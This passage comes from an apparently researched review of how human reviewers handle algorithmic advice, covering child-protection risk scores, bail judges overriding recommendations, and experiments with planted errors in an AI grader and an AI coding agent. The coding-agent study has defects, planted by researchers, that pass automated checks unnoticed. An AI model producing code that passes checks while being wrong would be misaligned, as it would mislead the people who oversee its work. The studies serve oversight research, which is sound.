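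Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, so they followed them too closely when their own private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

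In another experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it worked. This is probably because people can't tell which of their own facts are new until they know which ones the algorithm has already used. For example, the manager shouldn't add 60 umbrellas for the festival if the machine's 100 already includes them.

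In another experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. The three experiments are good evidence that people can use private information badly and that simple changes can help. But private information is fairly easy to separate from everything else in a product forecast. A doctor's impression of a patient may mix what the scan already shows with what the doctor saw at the bedside.

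In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own evidence and less because they underestimated the AI. Telling reviewers that the AI is reliable may therefore not be enough, since they can judge its reliability correctly and still give too much weight to their own evidence.

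Organisations can also ask people for just their private information. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes earlier work on predicting how long surgery will take, which suggested giving the algorithm people's adjustments for private information instead of their own forecasts. A surgeon who knows that a patient has an unusual complication might report that it will add 40 minutes, and the algorithm could learn from past cases how much weight to give such adjustments.

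## Can experienced workers tell when a risk score has been miscalculated?

From August 2016 to December 2017, workers on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used risk scores that were often wrong because of a software fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found that the workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown. This result is much more encouraging than that of the percentile experiment.

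But there is little sign that anyone on the hotline noticed the fault. The workers had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they could make a good decision without knowing the score was wrong.

### The score and the fault

The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For most of them, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family or to "screen out" the case. The worker can look up county records on everyone involved, such as criminal history and past contact with child welfare. These records contain hundreds of items, too many to go through systematically for every call, so the county wanted software to condense them. It asked for proposals in 2014 and introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive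 Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

The tool predicts how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to call the hotline about the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees only the highest of these scores. If one child scores 9 for removal and 14 for another call, and a sibling scores 11 and 6, the worker sees 14.

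If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the case for "mandatory" investigation. The worker can still screen it out, but needs a supervisor's approval.

The fault was in the queries that fetched the records. Some returned zero when the correct value was not zero, so the tool might score a family with five earlier reports as if it had none. A worker who opened the records would still find all five.

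De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what each score should have been. In the 10,946 referrals they used for a revised analysis in 2022, the score on the screen was too low in 53% of cases, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, though.

### What the workers did with wrong scores

The original analysis excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse. That left 11,802 referrals, each of which could concern several children.

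The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases whose correct score warranted a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also did not follow the tool blindly. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If an investigation counts as a warning that the displayed score is too low, their sensitivity was roughly 0.8, compared with −0.1 in the percentile experiment.

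The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After investigating families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

Workers were also about equally likely to investigate the highest-risk cases whatever score they saw, even when the tool's removal score was more than 12 points too low.

In the top band of risk scores, workers investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Below that band, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

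One likely reason is that failing to investigate can lead to a child's death, which is far worse than burdening a family with a needless visit. Workers may also find evidence of danger in a call or a record more easily than evidence that a child is safe.

People don't always correct mistakes in the cautious direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing calculation errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

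### Did anyone notice the fault?

Suppose a caller says that a small child has been alone all evening. The correct risk score is 18, but the screen shows 12 because the tool missed five earlier reports. The worker reads about those reports in the records and sends an investigator. The worker may never have thought about whether 12 was right, and might have sent an investigator with no score at all. In the data, though, it looks as if the worker spotted a bad score and overrode it.

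The revised analysis found a correlation of 0.90 between the correct score and the share of cases investigated even before the tool was introduced, when workers had no score to look at. Their decisions would therefore have fitted the correct score fairly well without the tool, because both drew on the same records.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation rose to 0.98 after the tool arrived. Workers also investigated more of the cases that should have had a flag, even though the fault hid most of the flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the scores in these cases were usually still fairly high. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history.

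De-Arteaga and colleagues also write that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. This implies that the workers hadn't detected it, as far as the researchers knew.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing risk scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm giving too much weight to the past or lacking context, and they rarely changed their decision to match the score.

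If Allegheny's workers behaved similarly, they would have given little thought to a score of 12, whether or not the score was correct. That alone could produce much of the gap between 60% and 30%.

The result for scores more than 12 points too low is also less impressive than it sounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that only 10% of the highest-risk cases were off by more than 5 points, so the result rests on at most a few hundred cases and probably far fewer. The 12-point gap is also for the removal score alone. Workers saw the highest score from either prediction, so the number on the screen may have been much closer to the correct one.

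Treating the recalculated score as the truth is also a problem because the score is a prediction, and the outcome it predicts depends partly on what the agency does and on who calls the hotline. A child can be in serious danger even if the family's score of 6 was calculated correctly.

The recalculation also used some facts that changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. An investigation could uncover such a fact and raise the recalculated score, making the decision to investigate look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had little effect on the scores.

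### A safeguard without error detection

Workers who decide mainly from the call and the records are a useful safeguard even if they never notice a fault, because a bad score can't sway their decisions much, whether it comes from a failed query or a badly designed model.

But workers who don't notice a fault can't report it, so the next family gets a wrong score too. Workers may also set aside correct scores as readily as wrong ones. Applying the original analysis's rates to the revised analysis's counts suggests that workers and supervisors screened out about 300 cases with correctly calculated flags and about 18 with mistaken ones, though this estimate is rough because the two analyses didn't use exactly the same referrals. Many of the 300 decisions may have been right, since the workers had information that the tool didn't. But with so many of the overrides falling on correctly calculated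 flags, the workers and supervisors don't seem to have been able to tell which flags were wrong.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing workers the same case with either the correct score or a wrong one. Workers who rely on their own information would make the same decision whichever score they saw, while those who detect errors would follow the correct score more closely and question the wrong one.

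The fault was also unusually easy to make up for. In terms of the small model in the previous section, the tool had misread a file that the workers also had. Their success is weak evidence of whether workers can make up for errors caused by facts missing from both the call and the records.

### What the revised analysis changed

The 2022 analysis compared cases with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score as when it showed the correct one.

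This result is strange because a worker who fully corrected for the fault would treat the two groups alike, and one who trusted the score would investigate the underestimated cases less often. The most likely explanation is that the fault didn't affect families at random. Returning zero changes nothing when the true count is zero, so the fault could distort scores most for families with long records. These families may have been at greater risk than even the correct score suggested. Once investigated, they were also much more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened.

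In the revised analysis, the chance of an investigation rose as the score on the screen fell further below the correct one, then levelled off once the gap reached about 5 points. The families with the largest gaps may have been the ones at greatest risk, so this rise doesn't necessarily show that reviewers step in more as errors grow.

The results for the mandatory flag are less reassuring. The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags workers should have seen, but rarely added a flag by mistake.

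| | Flag on screen | No flag on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The 57% rate is based on only 41 mistaken flags, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The difference between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

Comparing these cases with similar ones that had no flag is more informative, because it shows whether a mistaken flag changed what workers did. The odds of an investigation were about 2.5 times as high with the mistaken flag. Mistakenly flagged cases that workers investigated were less likely than similar ones to lead to services or a reopened case. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias. The increase in investigations had a p-value of 0.02, above their threshold of 0.01.

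Both comparisons may be right. Workers may have resisted mistaken flags a little more than correct ones but still investigated more families than they would have without the flags.

### Were the workers more accurate than the tool?

Researchers have tried to answer this for Allegheny without success. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports two analyses comparing the accuracy of the tool alone with that of workers using it. The tool alone was 4.5% more accurate in the first analysis and 2% less accurate in the second. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was better, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

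Their finding about race was more stable. In both analyses, the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their revised analysis. If the tool had chosen the cases by itself, the county would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, the figures were 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The gap was also 9 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the tool from widening it but didn't narrow it. They responded to the scores in much the same way whatever the child's race, and the gap was smaller than the tool alone would have produced because of the other information they used.

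### What the workers had in their favour

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit three features of the hotline. The workers could still consult the original records, many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The study couldn't test these separately because it examined decisions workers had already made.

The case for access to the records is the strongest. A worker who sees only a score of 12 can't tell that a fault has counted five earlier reports as zero, and the records are the obvious place to find those reports.

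The value of experience is less certain and may not last. Anyone who joined the hotline after August 2016 would have learned the job with a score on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether they would do as well as workers who learned without one, and suggest that agencies may need to teach people to interpret the records for themselves.

The evidence on mistaken flags somewhat supports the third condition. Workers seem to have had the most trouble with scores that were too high when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

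De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the facts behind each score could either help or hinder them in catching errors. In the earlier example, the screen would show "previous reports: 0", and a worker who had just read about five earlier reports might report the fault. Another worker might trust the summary and never open the records.

### What happened with similar tools

By 2021, 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of one such tool in a county where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of the trial's 4,681 referrals, the team could look up a score for the risk that a child would be removed from home.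 A score of 20 meant that the child was among the 5% at highest risk, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

Children whose team could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. Access to the score also seems to have kept some children out of the worst 1% on a broader measure of harm. Mistakes that lead to severe harm matter most in child protection, so the result is important if it holds up. Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29% in the first version of the paper, in January 2025, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

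The teams didn't get these results by following the scores, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without the tool did. Judging from their notes, the score seems to have prompted them to look at factors it left out, such as recent changes in the family. Like Allegheny's workers, they had information of their own, and they also knew what the algorithm took into account.

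The trial is good evidence that a score can help people make decisions, but weaker evidence that people improve on the score. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have done. They concluded that teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They also found that forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score would probably not help, a reason to doubt the value of mandatory flags. The trial didn't give teams miscalculated scores, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed them.

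Other studies have found smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county where teams could see scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with access to the scores investigated somewhat fewer low-risk cases. The scores had no such effect on higher-risk cases, and their influence faded after the first few months.

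Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used data from more than a million maltreatment investigations. The tools in that study were used after the decision to investigate, and Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tools had no clear effect on future maltreatment assessments.

If workers pay less attention to a score over time, a fault like Allegheny's will do less damage, but a correct score will also be less likely to alert them to a child they would otherwise have missed.

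## What happens to decisions when reviewers choose which recommendations to override?

Most reviewers, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, are free to disagree with their software. They tend to accept most of its recommendations, and whether their overrides help depends on which recommendations they override.

Bail courts provide some of the best evidence, because judges make thousands of similar decisions and the courts record what released defendants do next. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the 62 judges mentioned earlier, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They estimate that when overriding the algorithm, 90% of these judges did worse than it would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. The journal version gives the same figures.

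### Swapping one defendant for another

Before each hearing, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores depend on facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges. The report also recommends release or detention. It includes some facts that the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning. Judges usually decide from this report before they speak to the defendant, and the hearing generally takes less than five minutes.

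The study covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Per 1,000 cases, they overrode the algorithm to detain about 100 people and to release about 86. These overrides mainly changed who was released, and hardly changed how many. The judges released about 826 people per 1,000, compared with 840 if they had followed every recommendation.

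If a judge releases as many people as the algorithm would, the effect of the swaps on misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) is:

**change in misconduct rate = share of released defendants who were swapped in × (their risk − the risk of those swapped out)**

Suppose a judge releases 800 people, including 80 the algorithm advised detaining, and detains 80 others it advised releasing. If the 80 released against its advice each have a 30% risk of misconduct and the 80 detained against its advice each have a 20% risk, the overrides add 8 expected cases of misconduct, which raises the rate among those released by one percentage point. If the risks are reversed, the rate falls by one point.

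### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Courts never learn what detained defendants would have done if released, so nobody can observe the risk of the people swapped out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Evaluating the algorithm only on released defendants can still be misleading. If judges detained the low-scoring defendants who were in fact dangerous, the low-scoring defendants they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm would look more accurate than it was.

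Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by using the court's rota, which gave judges working at similar times a roughly random mix of defendants. They started with a cutoff on the risk score and estimated how often defendants at or below it would commit misconduct if the court released them all. If one judge did release them all, the misconduct rate among them would be a direct estimate, since that judge's defendants were much like other judges' defendants.

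Few judges are that lenient at every cutoff, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

They then repeated the estimate at other cutoffs, corresponding to release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They joined these estimates into a curve showing how much misconduct there would be at each release rate if the court released people strictly in order of their scores.

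Finally, they compared each judge with the curve:

**effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate**

The comparison has to use the same release rate because a strict judge can keep misconduct among released defendants low by releasing few people. This way, it measures how well judges identify risky defendants, separately from how many they are willing to detain. The researchers also adjusted for chance, which can easily make a judge with few cases look better or worse than they are.

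Without the random mix of defendants, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### How bad were the overrides?

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

A rough calculation from the study's averages shows where the loss came from. About 29% of the defendants judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those released on its advice. The estimated rate for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing was 13.8%, which implies that only about 10% of the people judges detained against its advice would have committed misconduct if released. Judges therefore released people with a 29% risk in place of people with a 10% risk,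 which is enough to raise overall misconduct by about 2 points.

The 10% is very uncertain because a small error in the 13.8% would change it a lot. But for the swaps to do no harm, the 13.8% would have to be about 16%, nearly three standard errors higher. So the evidence that the average judge did worse than the algorithm is fairly strong.

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much weaker. Its margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97% of judges. It also requires that the people judges detained were, on average, safer than those they released. The main estimates imply a misconduct rate of about 9% for everyone detained, and another way of drawing the line implies about 2%. The 2% figure is hard to believe because the detained defendants generally had longer criminal records, so the estimates may be somewhat too favourable to releasing everyone.

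Angelova and colleagues found little sign that judges were saving their overrides for the most harmful errors. Doing so might have justified more misconduct overall, for example if letting some people miss court dates helped judges prevent violent crime. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and the results were similar for violent crime alone.

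About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges seem to be real. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after adjusting for noise. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was about 0.7 points worse in the second.

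To find out what the better judges did, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a low-skill group, who each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. A judge with an 85% probability of being worse would count as high-skill, so this group isn't the same as the 10% who beat the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

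The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same levels of risk, and they gave similar weight to the facts it used. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this may be a coincidence, because the researchers tested several characteristics and the result only just reached statistical significance.

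An organisation therefore couldn't have identified the better reviewers by their CVs or override rates. It would have needed to know how their decisions turned out.

The researchers also built a model to imitate each group of judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the risk score. Whatever the judges added beyond those facts helped the high-skill group, who did better than their model, and hurt the low-skill group, who did worse than theirs.

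Angelova and colleagues think the high-skill judges were making good use of private information, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The researchers had sorted the judges by performance, so once the imitations of both groups turned out equally good, whatever the imitations missed had to differ between the groups. Adding the private facts they could code from the reports, such as homelessness, explained very little more. The low-skill judges' use of all the recorded facts, including private ones, accounted for only about 1.0 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct.

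Part of the difference may come from the conditions judges set for people they released. High-skill judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, judges who impose them will have better records even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous.

Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. The study counts anyone who can't pay bail as detained, so some of the harmful swaps may have happened because a risky defendant could pay and a safer one couldn't. In those cases, the judge may not have meant to detain the safer defendant.

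*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that when parole officers overrode an algorithm to impose closer supervision, reoffending fell. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so this finding doesn't show that the officers chose the right people. To show that, researchers would need to compare the results with those from closely supervising the same number of people picked at random or by score.

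### A randomised trial of showing judges the score

Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, can show what judges would have done without an algorithm, because it randomized whether the judge saw a risk score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first field experiment of its kind.

The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

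In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They could calculate a recommendation for every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| | Judge not shown the score | Judge shown the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, though the score called for cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
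| Cash bail, though the score called for a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the recommendations by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Judges who saw the recommendations still overrode 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. In both places, judges rejected harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones.

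Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well with a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but it can be compared between cases with and without the score because cases were randomly assigned to the two groups. Each group should therefore contain the same share of people who would behave well. If judges with the score give signature bonds to 5 more of these people per 100 cases, they must impose cash bail on 5 fewer.

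Seeing the score did not significantly affect either kind of mistake, and judges became no better at choosing which recommendations to override. *Man and machine* similarly reports that the wider research suggests risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

A judge had to make every decision in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score alone would have done. The range was narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judges' decisions did. It would also have led to more mistakes overall in predicting violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

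(These are interim data, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.)

The trial and the mid-Atlantic study make different comparisons, which may explain why judges did better than the score in the trial but mostly did worse in the mid-Atlantic study. In Wisconsin, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Because the score recommended cash bail so often, most of those recommendations would probably have been false alarms however well it ranked people by risk.

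The result also depends on how much each mistake matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the formula:

**expected loss = share of cases with missed misconduct + ℓ × share with needless cash bail**

Their main comparison sets ℓ to 1, so that a needless cash bail counts as much as a missed violent crime. The score would compare better with a smaller ℓ. Angelova and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. It is therefore quite possible for an algorithm to rank defendants better than most judges do and still have a detention threshold so low that following every recommendation would be a mistake.

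### Following advice that fits a stereotype

*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or the reviewer's existing beliefs. Suppose a score marks 100 Black and 100 white defendants as high-risk, and is equally accurate for both groups. If a judge accepts the score for 90 of the Black defendants but only 70 of the white ones, the court will treat the two groups differently even though the score didn't. The judge's overall agreement rate of 80% would not show this difference.

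Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. The first, with 605 participants, examined only automation bias and found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than they followed the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

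The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and selective adherence could also be too small or unreliable an effect to appear in every experiment.

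In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' risk, with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice led people to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and to lower them more for white ones. The participants weren't judges and their answers didn't affect real defendants, so the experiment shows that this bias can happen but is weak evidence of how common it is in court.

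The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for a similar one who was white. The judges might have had private information that justified some of these overrides, which is difficult to rule out with court records.

In later work on Kentucky, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. The judges had therefore gained no new information about the defendant. Albright thinks judges follow lenient recommendations because they will take less of the blame if a released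 defendant commits a crime.

Judges' own circumstances can also affect which recommendations they follow. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to accept recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their acceptance rate soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The temporary increase apparently had little to do with the defendants.

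Other evidence from real decisions is more reassuring about race. In Wisconsin, showing judges the score had no significant effect on their mistakes for either white or non-white defendants. Allegheny's hotline workers also responded to scores in much the same way whatever the child's race. Selective adherence seems to be a risk in some places and not others, and nobody has yet shown reliably why.

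### Useful facts and vivid ones

*Man and machine* distinguishes between two things a judge can add to a risk score, useful private information and noise. Noise includes the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner, which may feel informative without predicting much. Judges can find the two hard to tell apart, since both give them a reason to think that a case is different.

The low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city often gave weight to the wrong facts. They were much less likely than the high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

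A fact that predicts misconduct can still be a bad reason to override an algorithm that has already used it. Judges in both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole than someone else with the same detailed risk score. The algorithm had already taken probation and parole into account, so the judges were probably counting them twice.

The clearest example of noise is how judges reacted to unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after a hearing for someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge usually wasn't the one who had released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the hearing gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points before returning to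 normal. The extra people detained were mainly those the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct rates didn't noticeably improve.

Release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among low-skill judges and didn't fall among high-skill judges, but with so few judges this difference is only suggestive. The difference by race is better supported, with release rates falling by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. A shocking case seems to have made judges override lenient advice mainly for defendants who fitted their picture of a violent criminal, so vivid but irrelevant events may be one cause of selective adherence.

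The judges' own accounts fit this pattern. In a survey of 28 judges, the high-skill ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The sample is small, and people don't always know or admit what influences them, but a judge could at least act on the last three factors, for instance by ordering treatment or setting bail the defendant can afford.

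Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the private facts about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, so that judges can learn which facts matter. This could correct judges who are too trusting, but it would help overly suspicious judges much less, because the people they detain provide no such feedback.

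## Are more obvious errors caught more often?

Records from bail courts and child-protection hotlines show what reviewers decided, but they rarely show which of the machine's mistakes reviewers could reasonably have noticed. Researchers can instead plant errors in a machine's output, so that they know where the mistakes are and can count how many people notice them.

People in these experiments catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones. But how obvious an error is often has little to do with how much harm it would do.

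### Larger errors in an AI grader's scores

The most direct evidence on error size comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten scales, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and gave their own scores. They then saw the system's scores and its reasons, rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own scores.

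The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones at least two points away. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but didn't say that anyone had tampered with it. They later discarded the planted errors that nobody could have verified from the video alone and those where the experts' own scores gave no clear answer, leaving 26 errors.

In the table, an expert counts as noticing an error if they rated their agreement with the system's score at 1 or 2. Experts also rated their agreement that low for 10% of the system's correct scores, and the last column uses this figure as the false-alarm rate for all three error sizes.

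| Size of planted error | Share noticed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

Unlike the reviewers in the percentile experiment, these experts did better as errors grew. People in an experiment on content reporting also found large errors easier to correct than small ones. But the experts still let 45% of four-point errors pass, even though in those cases the system gave the lowest possible score when the highest was right, or the reverse.

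The experts also had two advantages that many reviewers lack. They had already scored each video themselves, so they could compare their score with the system's, and the video contained everything they needed to check the planted errors.

The rise from 29% to 55% is based on an average of fewer than nine errors of each size. All 12 experts saw the same errors, so a few unusually subtle two-point errors could account for much of the rise. It may also partly reflect how easy the videos were to judge. On a five-point scale, a four-point error is possible only where the right score is 1 or 5, and those scores may be the easiest to judge. For example, a video that never asks the viewer a question clearly deserves a 1 for embedded questions, while a 3 for pacing is debatable.

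One researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which is a weakness of the study. But the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used averages of the experts' original scores instead.

The experts noticed 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, though there were only 9 generous errors and 17 harsh ones. This fits the experiment with Greek teachers, who deferred more to a supposed AI grader when it was too harsh.

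### Silent and visible failures of a coding agent

Researchers can make the same kind of coding agent fail visibly or silently. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent through six short programming tasks. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, it wrote code that was wrong but passed the automatic checks (a silent defect). On the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem.

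Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions, so code could pass them and still be wrong.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily spotted the visible failures but don't give a rate. A high rate would be weak evidence of vigilance, because the software had already caught these errors and participants needed a passing result before they could move on.

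The silent defects differed widely in how often people fixed them:

| Task | What the faulty code did | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Left duplicates that differed only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
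| Attendance | Dropped people who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class times | Merged classes held back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

With about 12 people per task, only the difference between the extremes is clear. The likely reason is that the billing task mentions refunds, so an obvious test is to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total is zero. The class-times defect was a single extra equals sign in the code, and to expose it a participant had to think of trying two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends.

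The harm a defect would do doesn't seem to explain the differences. Participants fixed the defect that lost people from a class register half as often as the one that left duplicate tags, though losing people is arguably worse.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But spending more time wasn't enough by itself to get the defect fixed. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the class-times task and 6.1 minutes on the billing task.

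#### What people checked

Most participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. The 43 missed defects break down as follows:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
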